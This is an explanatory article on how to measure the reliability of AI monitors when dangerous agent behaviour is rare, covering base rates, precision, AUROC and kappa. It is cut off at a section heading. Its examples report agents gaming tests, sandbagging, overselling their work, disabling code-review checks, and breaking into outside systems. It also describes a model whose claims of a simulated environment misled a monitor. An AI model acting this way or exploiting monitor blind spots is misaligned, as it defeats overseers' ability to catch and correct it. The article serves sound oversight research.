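# Measuring AI monitor reliability when the dangerous behaviour is rare

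## What is an AI monitor, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

An AI monitor is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads records of another AI system's behaviour and flags the suspicious ones. Developers use monitors mainly to watch agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by writing code, running commands and calling other programs. Agents produce far more text than staff can read. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to the companies' own figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

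The value of that oversight depends on how often the monitors are right. This is hard to measure because the behaviour they look for is rare, and percentages that describe common events well can be badly misleading for rare ones. Doctors faced the same problem when screening for uncommon diseases, and much of the vocabulary comes from medicine.

### From record to flag

A monitor usually judges a session, which is one complete record of an AI's work on a task or conversation. The record can include the request, the AI's written reasoning, every command it ran and the results. Some monitors read all of this, while others read only part, such as the AI's output without the request. The monitor then gives the session a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and the developer chooses a threshold. A score above the threshold produces a flag, which marks the session as suspect and in need of review.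 A monitor that answers only yes or no also has a threshold, set by the wording of its instructions. For example, "flag anything odd" sets a lower threshold than "flag only on strong evidence".

Lowering the threshold makes a monitor flag more dangerous sessions, but also more harmless ones. Hall and Thompson (2026) measured this trade-off in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using agent records that human reviewers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had labelled for misbehaviour. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless records, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking (an agent cheating on its task) and about 80% of the sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested were not feasible where almost every case has to be caught, but were extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is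 on average.

Much of this reading happens offline, meaning after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how human reviewers then usually examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most of its internal use of frontier agents. Other monitors work live and block an action before it takes effect.

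People review only a small fraction of the records that AI monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Automated filters and AI-written summaries determine which ones. If a filter discards a dangerous session that the monitor flagged, no reviewer sees it, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators check how many flagged records the filters discard before human review. GovAI similarly criticizes Anthropic's published tests for giving the share of test attacks that the monitors flag but not the share that reaches human reviewers, which cannot be higher and may be lower.

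### How rare the behaviour is

For coding agents there is a public measurement from real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reported on 8,600 real sessions that the research organisation Transluce had examined, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work with coding agents. The study looked for two behaviours. Overselling means that the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work more complete or better checked than the record supports. Monitor evasion means that the agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for instance by disabling a test or skipping a required review. (Despite the name, it does not mean fooling an AI monitor.)

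A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule that someone else must approve changes to a shared codebase, merged its own unreviewed work, and then switched the rule back on.

| Share of sessions with the behaviour | Public sessions (SWE-chat) | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, any degree | 14.7% | 0.7% |
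| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, any degree | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The base rate, the share of all sessions that contain the behaviour in question, evidently depends heavily on whose sessions are counted and how the behaviour is defined. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases in the public data, almost half. Transluce suggests this is because that user's sessions contained explicit rules for code review, so there was something to evade. Many sessions contain no check at all. The rates also depend on the judgment of a language model, Claude Opus 5, which applied a long written rubric. Under that rubric, it had to call a case severe only on strong evidence and settle any doubt as "not severe", so the severe rates are probably too low.

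Transluce gives each rate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval reflects only chance variation in sampling, so it does not widen to account for wrong labels or an unrepresentative sample. For the 1.9% figure, based on 4,990 sessions, the standard formula gives roughly 1.5% to 2.3%. That range is too narrow, because the formula treats sessions as independent, and 41 cases from one user are hardly independent.

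More serious behaviour is rarer by orders of magnitude. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company searched about 481 million records for more. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The incidents comprised seven runs, which gives a rate of about one in 69 million records. The true rate could be higher because the search may have missed some incidents, as an earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth.

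In those four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Developers most fear an AI that pursues its own aims and quietly sabotages the people overseeing it, but there may be no confirmed case of this in real use. Without real cases, nobody can count how many a monitor catches. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are sessions they construct to contain dangerous behaviour.

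### The two-by-two table

Suppose that a developer's agents produce 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitor flags 80% of the dangerous sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, but a rate of 1 dangerous session in 10,000 is plausible, since it lies between the rates for Transluce's severe cases and Anthropic's break-ins. Transluce checked 3,671 of its own sessions for monitor evasion. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain no dangerous sessions about 69% of the time. Every session falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is dangerous and whether the monitor flags it.

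| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures each divide one number in this table by another.

- **Base rate**: dangerous sessions as a share of all sessions, 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01%. Epidemiologists call it prevalence.
- **Sensitivity**: the share of dangerous sessions that the monitor flags, 80 / 100 = 80%. Machine-learning researchers call it recall. The remaining 20% is the miss rate.
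- **Specificity**: the share of harmless sessions that the monitor leaves unflagged, 989,901 / 999,900 = 99%. The remaining 1% is the false-positive rate.
- **Precision**: the share of flagged sessions that are truly dangerous, 80 / 10,079 = 0.8%, which means that most flags are false. Physicians call it positive predictive value.

Filling in the table requires knowing which sessions are dangerous. In a test, the testers learn this from the reference standard, the procedure whose results they treat as the truth. It is usually expert review, as with the METR labels that Hall and Thompson used, and experts can be wrong. In daily operation, there is no such procedure for the vast majority of sessions. The developer sees only the totals on the right, 10,079 flagged and 989,921 not flagged, and has to work out the rest.

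The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. Here the monitor is right about 80 dangerous and 989,901 harmless sessions out of a million, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A program that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it would be right about all 999,900 harmless sessions, even though it would miss all 100 dangerous ones.

The reason is visible once accuracy is written as a weighted average:

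accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

With a base rate of 0.01%, sensitivity has only one ten-thousandth of the weight in a monitor's accuracy. If the monitor caught all 100 dangerous sessions instead of 80, its accuracy would rise by 0.002 percentage points. Accuracy also counts every error equally, so a missed act of sabotage lowers it as much as a false alarm that wastes half an hour of a reviewer's time. To be more accurate than the silent program, a monitor must catch more dangerous sessions than it raises false alarms. A monitor that catches 80 can therefore raise at most 79 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless sessions, which requires a specificity above 99.99%.

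Anthropic's monitors appear to raise fewer false alarms than the one in the example. If they read every record and flag at most two in a thousand, their specificity must be at least about 99.8%, because false alarms cannot outnumber flags. A monitor with 99.8% specificity would raise a fifth as many false alarms as the one in the example. That is still about 2,000 per million sessions, and the monitor would still be less accurate than one that never flags anything.

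### Consistent is not the same as correct

People who call a monitor reliable may mean that its verdicts are consistent or that they are correct. Verdicts are consistent if they agree when the monitor is run twice on the same session, or when a second monitor or a human reviewer judges that session too. Psychologists who study measurement use "reliability" only for consistency and call correctness "validity". In everyday speech, and in much writing about AI, "reliable" covers both.

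Consistency is much easier to check, since it takes only a second judgement and no reference standard. Transluce built a form of this check into its rubric by requiring the judge model to mark a verdict as a "tough call" if repeated judgements of the same session would split about evenly. The mark flags unstable verdicts, but it doesn't catch those that are stable and wrong.

Two copies of the silent program agree on all million sessions, and both miss all 100 dangerous ones. Real monitors can also miss the same sessions, for less obvious reasons. When Anthropic tested new offline monitors that read an agent's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the worst of its incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A second monitor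 reading the same text could well accept it too, and the two would then agree. METR's investigators had a similar problem when they used AI to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson quote their warning that the analysing model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose record it was reading.

When two raters give opposite verdicts on a session, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 1,000 sessions, they have made at least 1,000 errors between them. They may also both be wrong on sessions where they agree, and their agreement does not show how often this happens.

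### Actions, sessions and incidents

A sensitivity of 80% also means little unless the reader knows what was counted. A monitor may judge single actions, such as one command, or whole sessions. A developer may instead ask only whether an incident, which can spread over many sessions, was discovered at all.

Anthropic's own test shows how much sensitivity can differ when counted by incident and by session. Of the three incidents the company studied in depth, the offline monitors missed the Mythos 5 case and caught the other two, a sensitivity of 67% by incident. But one of the two they caught consisted of four separate runs, so the three incidents make six sessions. The monitors caught five of the six sessions (83%) if they flagged all four runs, but only two (33%) if they flagged just one, and sensitivity by incident is 67% either way. The gap could be even larger for the Hugging Face break-in,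 where the agents involved left about 1,300 session records. A single flag among them could have revealed the incident, yet sensitivity by session would be less than 0.1% if all 1,300 count as dangerous.

A monitor's sensitivity can be much lower when measured by action than by session. Suppose each dangerous session in the running example contains ten harmful actions, and the monitor has a 15% chance of catching each one. If the catches are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so the monitor's sensitivity is 15% by action but about 80% by session. False alarms also accumulate over a session. With 100 actions in each harmless session, a false-positive rate of 0.01% per action becomes about 1% per session, so the monitor needs a specificity of 99.99% on actions to reach about 99% on sessions. The base rate is also lower for actions. A million sessions of 100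 actions each contain 100 million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, or 0.001%, which is a tenth of the rate of dangerous sessions.

Assuming that misses are independent is optimistic. If an agent's reasoning leads the monitor to miss the first harmful action, the same reasoning will probably lead it to miss the second and the tenth. Misses then cluster within sessions, so a monitor that catches 15% of harmful actions will catch fewer than 80% of the sessions that contain them.

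## How many of a monitor's alarms are real when the behaviour is rare?

The probability that a flagged session is dangerous is the monitor's precision, not its sensitivity. In the running example, precision is 0.8%, so reviewers have to open 126 flagged sessions, on average, to find a dangerous one.

### From base rate to precision

Precision follows from the base rate, the sensitivity and the specificity by Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given danger into the probability of danger given a flag:

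precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both dangerous and flagged. The denominator is the share that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly. In the running example, the numerator is 0.0001 × 0.80 = 0.00008. False alarms add 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999 to the denominator, so the precision is 0.00008 / 0.010079, or 0.8%.

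The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the monitor reads a session, the odds that it is dangerous are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

Here the ratio is 80% / 1% = 80, so a flag raises the odds that a session is dangerous from 1:9,999 to 80:9,999, or about 1:125. The odds are still low after this 80-fold increase because the session was very unlikely to be dangerous before it was flagged.

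For half the flags to be real, the odds after a flag must be 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 9,999. With a sensitivity of 80%, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.8 / 9,999, or about 0.008%. Raising sensitivity barely improves precision. A monitor that caught all 100 dangerous sessions but still flagged 1% of the harmless ones would have a precision of 1.0%. One that caught 80 but flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones would reach 7.4%.

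The table gives the precision of a monitor with 80% sensitivity at other base rates and false-positive rates.

| Base rate | 5% false positives | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 58% | 87% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% |

Whenever the behaviour becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the precision where it was.

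### The same problem in computer security

Security researchers met this problem in the 1990s in intrusion detection, the automatic search of computer logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If ten records make one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a perfect detector would raise two real alarms and one false alarm a day. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of all alarms would be real.

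Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detection system can achieve more than its ability to recognise intrusions does, and doubted that any detector could get the rate low enough. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the required rate with published test results and was slightly less pessimistic. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the required rate, but those that look for anything unusual raised false alarms at least ten times too often.

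Axelsson also considered how false alarms affect the people who answer them. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. Axelsson recalls old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. If reviewers of AI sessions become so used to false flags that they dismiss half of the real ones, a monitor with 80% sensitivity has an effective sensitivity of 40%.

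Low precision does not by itself make a monitor useless, however, because the costs of the two errors can differ enormously. A flag is worth reviewing if

precision × benefit of a real catch > (1 − precision) × cost of a false alarm

At odds of 1 to 125, reviewing the flags is worthwhile if one catch matters more than the work of dismissing 125 false alarms. At half an hour each, that work takes about 62 hours, which is little for discovering sabotage. The share of flags that must be correct depends on what a false alarm does. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates this share for a monitor that flags faulty steps in a model's reasoning so that the model reconsiders them. In one case, more than 70% of the flags could be wrong and the monitor would still improve the results. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, 56% to 59% of the flags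 had to be correct, because false alarms often led the model to abandon sound reasoning.

The number of flags is a separate obstacle. Reviewing all 10,079 flags in the running example would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's working time. People at Anthropic read about 50 flags a week, and at that rate the review would take nearly four years.

### Checking the flags a second time

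The usual remedy is a second stage, in which a stronger monitor or a careful reviewer examines only the flagged sessions. If this stage has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it confirms 76 of the 80 dangerous sessions and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones.

| Sessions remaining | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
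| After the first stage | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| After the second stage | 76 | 100 | 43% |

The second stage multiplies the 1-to-125 odds that an alarm is real by another 95, which gives about 0.76 to 1. People now have 176 sessions to read instead of 10,079. Overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 76% because the second stage misses four dangerous sessions, and it can't recover the 20 that the first stage missed.

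This calculation optimistically assumes that the second stage clears the first stage's false alarms as reliably as it clears ordinary harmless sessions. The 9,999 false alarms are the harmless sessions that most resemble dangerous ones, at least by the first monitor's criteria. If the second stage also tends to mistake them for dangerous sessions, and clears only half of them instead of 99%, about 5,000 remain and precision is only 1.5%. In the extreme case, where the second stage is a copy of the first and always gives the same result, it confirms all 10,079 flags and precision stays at 0.8%.

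A developer therefore needs to know how the second stage performs on sessions the first stage has flagged, and its specificity on a general test set does not show this. Giving the two stages different evidence may make their mistakes less alike. For instance, a second stage that read only the commands and their results would not have seen the reasoning that misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 case.

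A developer more worried about misses could run both monitors on every session and flag any session that either one flags. If their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 99% of the dangerous sessions, but they would also raise about 19,900 false alarms, and precision would fall to 0.5%. But if the other monitor also missed every session that the better one missed, the pair would catch only 95%, the same as the better monitor alone.

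### Benchmarks that assume 8%

Some recent benchmarks report precision at an assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict if an agent will act unethically from the early steps of a task, each of which looks defensible by itself. In one example, an agent running university admissions publishes its criteria, adjusts the weights and discusses how well applicants suit the faculty, all to prepare for favouring chosen candidates.

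The benchmark gives each monitor's miss rate, and its precision if 8% of cases were unethical. The 8% comes from the share of malicious requests in collections of real chatbot conversations. The researchers acknowledge that this measures what users ask for rather than what agents do, but use it as the closest substitute they have. It is close to some of the rates that Transluce found for mild misconduct, such as 5.7% for overselling in its own sessions, but far above the rates for severe misconduct.

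In the last column of the table below, each model's error rates stay the same and only the base rate changes, to 0.01% as in the running example.

| Monitor | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.8% | 44.5% | 0.09% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 44.5% | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.8% | 89.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 52.3% | 87.8% | 0.8% |
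| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | unknown |

The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of the unethical cases and had a precision of at least 70%. None of these models met both conditions, even when 8% of cases were unethical. If 90% of a monitor's flags are correct at that rate, only about 1% would be correct when 0.01% of cases are unethical.

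GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the test, so its estimated precision is 100% at any base rate. But the test contained at most 1,000 ethical cases, and a monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 1,000 such cases. If GPT-5.4's true rate were that high, its precision at a base rate of 0.01% would be about 2%.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue partway through a task, has a similar base rate of 8.1%, which it describes as realistic. A language model acting as the monitor caught 95.4% of the rogue cases with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, giving a precision of 60%. A monitor that matched fixed patterns caught 86%, which looks decent on its own, but it also flagged 78% of the harmless cases. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1.1, so a flag raises the probability of misconduct only from 8.1% to 8.9%. The language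 model is far better, but its precision would fall below 0.2% at a base rate of 0.01%.

### Which measures change with the base rate

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of dangerous cases than real use does, because a test with one dangerous session in 10,000 would measure sensitivity very poorly. Some measures therefore change when the monitor moves from the test set to real use, even if it treats dangerous and harmless sessions the same way as before. The table shows this for the monitor in the running example. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either of them is low.

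| Measure | Formula | Test set, 50% dangerous | Real use, 0.01% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts / all verdicts | 89.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | real catches / all flags | 98.8% | 0.8% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) | 0.88 | 0.016 |
| Sensitivity | real catches / dangerous sessions | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | unflagged harmless / all harmless | 99% | 99% |
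| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| G-mean | √(sensitivity × specificity) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Accuracy, precision, F1 and Cohen's kappa combine dangerous and harmless sessions in the proportions in which they occur, so they change with the base rate. Sensitivity is calculated from dangerous sessions only and specificity from harmless sessions only, so neither depends on the base rate, and nor does any measure calculated from these two alone. Sensitivity and the measures that use it can still change if the dangerous sessions in real use are harder to recognise than those in the test, but then the monitor's performance really has changed.

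F1 can be badly misleading when comparing AI models that misbehave at different rates. The blog post *CoT monitorability* gives the example of a monitor with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity applied to several models. For a model that cheats on 90% of its tasks, F1 is 0.99. For a model that cheats on 1%, the post puts F1 at 0.33, though its own formula gives 0.66. With either figure, the model that cheats less appears harder to monitor, even though the monitor catches the same share of its cheating.

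In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI use the square of the g-mean, which is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. They wanted to compare how easily a monitor can detect certain properties of different models' behaviour, so they needed a measure that does not depend directly on how often each model misbehaves. Their measure also gives zero to a monitor that flags everything, whereas F1 can be high for such a monitor if most cases are positive.

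Meta researchers make a related case for balanced accuracy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider a developer who uses a language model to grade the output of several others and wants to know which of them misbehaves more often. If a fraction x of a model's outputs are bad, the grader will flag a fraction

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

When the true rate of a behaviour rises, the measured rate rises by that increase multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a J of 0.79, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two models is measured as 7.9 points. Graders with a higher J preserve more of the difference, and balanced accuracy ranks graders in the same order as J on a more familiar scale.

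Collot and colleagues checked this in 100,000 simulated comparisons. Selecting a grader by balanced accuracy gave the one that best ranked the models in 75% of comparisons, versus 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But the models' true rates of misbehaviour in the simulation ranged from 1% to 50%, and the argument weakens when the behaviour is much rarer.

Suppose the number of dangerous sessions per million doubles from 100 to 200. The monitor in the running example would go from about 10,079 flags to 10,158. Nobody would notice an increase of 79, because the number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100. A monitor with the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 0.01% would go from 180 flags to 260, which is far more than chance would explain. Yet J is almost the same for both monitors, at 0.79 and 0.80, because it measures how many flags each additional dangerous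 session adds on average, not how much the number of false alarms varies.

Anyone who has to review the flags has a more basic objection. We can compare the monitor in the running example with another that has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | 80% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 89.5% | 92.5% |
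| G-mean | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Dangerous sessions caught | 80 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The monitor with ten times as many false alarms scores higher on J, balanced accuracy and the g-mean. It catches 15 more dangerous sessions but raises about 6,000 extra false alarms for each one. A developer who fears a catastrophe might accept that trade, but anyone who ranks the monitors by balanced accuracy accepts it automatically. Balanced accuracy gives the 100 dangerous sessions as a group the same weight as the 999,900 harmless ones, so one miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms. In plain accuracy, one miss counts as much as one false alarm. Neither ratio is based on how bad a miss or a false alarm actually is.

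Another weakness of the g-mean is that very different monitors can share a score. As *CoT monitorability* points out, a monitor with 64% sensitivity and perfect specificity has the same g-mean as one with 80% for both. Guan and colleagues note that their monitors usually have a specificity near 100%, so the score mostly tracks sensitivity, which suits their purpose. But at 80% sensitivity, reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% removes 99% of the false alarms and only raises the squared g-mean from 0.792 to 0.800.

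Collot and colleagues concede in their limitations section that a grader with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision or more false positives, and they recommend looking at the separate error rates as well. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors on several kinds of misbehaviour, reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. A reader can calculate every measure in the table above from those two rates and a base rate, but can't recover the two rates from balanced accuracy alone.

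### What AUROC hides

These measures all describe a monitor at one threshold, but researchers often prefer a figure that covers every threshold. They plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under it, or AUROC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous session gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate either.

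An AUROC of 0.99 means that a dangerous session outscores 99% of harmless sessions on average. If there are 999,900 harmless sessions, an average of 9,999 still score higher than a dangerous one.

The area also gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, though a monitor of rare behaviour can operate only at the far left of the curve. Everything that happens below a false-positive rate of 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the AUROC. Two invented monitors show how much can disappear in that sliver:

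- Monitor A gives 90% of dangerous sessions higher scores than any harmless session, and scores the other 10% no differently from harmless ones.
- Monitor B scatters the dangerous sessions evenly among the most suspicious 10% of harmless ones.

Monitors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.95. If the developer can tolerate 100 false alarms per million sessions, monitor A finds at least 90 of the 100 dangerous sessions. Monitor B will probably find none, since its sensitivity at that false alarm rate is 0.1%.

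Real monitors show a milder form of the same gap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that combine an agent's observable behaviour with its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it runs. On one dataset, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of cases with at most 5% false positives. On another, it caught 72% despite a lower AUROC of 0.935. Both fell short of the 80% the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a useful alarm.

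*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared several ways of detecting harmful requests from activations. All the methods trained on labelled examples had an AUROC above 0.96, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, one caught 71% of harmful requests on average and another caught 61%. Sensitivity at that false-positive rate also differed by up to 34 percentage points between the language models tested.

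The advice to report sensitivity at a fixed, low false-positive rate is older than AI monitoring. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) traces it to 2022 work on privacy by Carlini and colleagues, who studied attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They found that an attack could look strong on average yet identify nobody at a realistic threshold, so they recommended reporting sensitivity at false-positive rates below 0.1%. *Reasoning's Razor* found that letting a detector reason before its verdict can improve its overall accuracy but lower its sensitivity at the strict thresholds at which it would have to operate.

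Other researchers recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity and makes false alarms much more visible when most cases are harmless. But precision depends on the test set's base rate. If half the test cases are dangerous, almost any competent monitor will have a good curve, so researchers have to recalculate the curve for the base rate they expect in use.

### Choosing a realistic threshold

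Hall and Thompson reported sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate in their October 2026 retest of AI auditors, which is more informative than an AUROC. They gave records from METR's MALT dataset to GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested a year earlier, and to three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the records. (A refusal matters for a monitor. Unless the developer counts it as a flag, the session goes through unexamined.)

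Every model recognised the clearest cases, but others were harder. In one of the clearest, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system for solving programming problems, but noticed that it shared a software library with the program that graded it. It described its plan in its reasoning and altered the scoring function so that every answer would pass. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. That rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms in a million sessions. If a monitor caught 80% of the behaviour, about 6% of sessions would have to contain it for half the flags to be real. If 0.01% of sessions contained it, only one flag in about 630 would be real.

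This supports Hall and Thompson's doubts about relying on such auditors to catch nearly every case. They are more hopeful about using auditors to estimate how common misbehaviour is, but that works only if the misbehaviour is fairly common. With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% sensitivity, the auditor would flag 5.0000% of sessions if none were dangerous and 5.0075% if one in 10,000 were. To detect that difference, a developer would need to know the false-positive rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

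A developer can also start from the number of sessions that people have time to read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) does this for agents that wrongly report success. The 10% of sessions that a simple detector based on word statistics ranked most suspicious contained 72% of the false reports, and half of the sessions it flagged did contain one. For the best language model judge, the top 10% contained only 13% of the false reports, barely more than the 10% expected from a random sample.

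The share of sessions a monitor flags also limits its precision. For a given share, precision is highest when the monitor catches every dangerous session, and it then equals the base rate divided by that share. Anthropic's monitors flag one to two records in every thousand. If one record in 10,000 were dangerous, at most 5% to 10% of their flags could be real.

For rare behaviour, the most useful results are sensitivity at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, together with the precision and the number of flags per million sessions at several plausible base rates. A ROC curve can show these low false-positive rates if its horizontal axis is logarithmic or stops early. Axelsson cut the false-positive axis off at 0.01%.

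Measuring such low false-positive rates takes many harmless sessions. In the running example, half the flags would be real if the monitor's false-positive rate were 0.008%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that level, a tester needs about 37,500 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Developers have plenty of harmless sessions from ordinary use. Almost every session there is harmless, so the share that the monitor flags is nearly the same as its false-positive rate. In the running example, the monitor flags 1.008% of sessions and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because it requires dangerous sessions.

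## What does Cohen's kappa show when almost every case is harmless?

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960, and researchers now routinely use it to compare an AI model's labels with those of human experts. In the running example, the monitor and the reference standard agree on 99.0% of sessions, but their kappa is only 0.016.

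### How kappa corrects for chance

The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, explain the numerator as the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, and the denominator as the amount that perfect raters would have achieved. To find the chance agreement, suppose that the monitor still flags 1.0079% of sessions and the reference standard still calls 0.01% dangerous, but that each picks its sessions without regard to the other. The calculation for the running example then has four steps:

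1. The two agree on 80 dangerous and 989,901 harmless sessions, so observed agreement is 0.989981.
2. By chance, both would say yes to 0.010079 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 of the sessions, and both would say no to 0.989921 × 0.9999 = 0.989822.
3. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.989823.
4. Kappa is (0.989981 − 0.989823) / (1 − 0.989823) = 0.000158 / 0.010177 = 0.016.

In a million sessions, chance would produce agreement on 989,823. Perfect agreement would add 10,177 to that, and the monitor adds 158.

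In the next table, the monitor stays at 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and only the base rate changes. The last column gives the verbal labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which many researchers still use.

| Base rate | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Landis and Koch label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.5% | 50.0% | 0.79 | substantial |
| 10% | 97.1% | 82.9% | 0.83 | almost perfect |
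| 1% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 0.57 | moderate |
| 0.1% | 98.98% | 98.82% | 0.13 | slight |
| 0.01% | 98.998% | 98.982% | 0.016 | slight |

Kappa rises a little at first as dangerous sessions become rarer, because this monitor's main weakness is missing them and there are fewer to miss. Below a base rate of 10%, false alarms become the main problem, as they are for precision. At very low base rates, kappa falls almost tenfold each time the behaviour becomes ten times rarer.

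Epidemiologists have long known that kappa depends strongly on the true prevalence of a condition. Thompson and Walter (1988) discussed this in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*.

### Why the labels do not carry over

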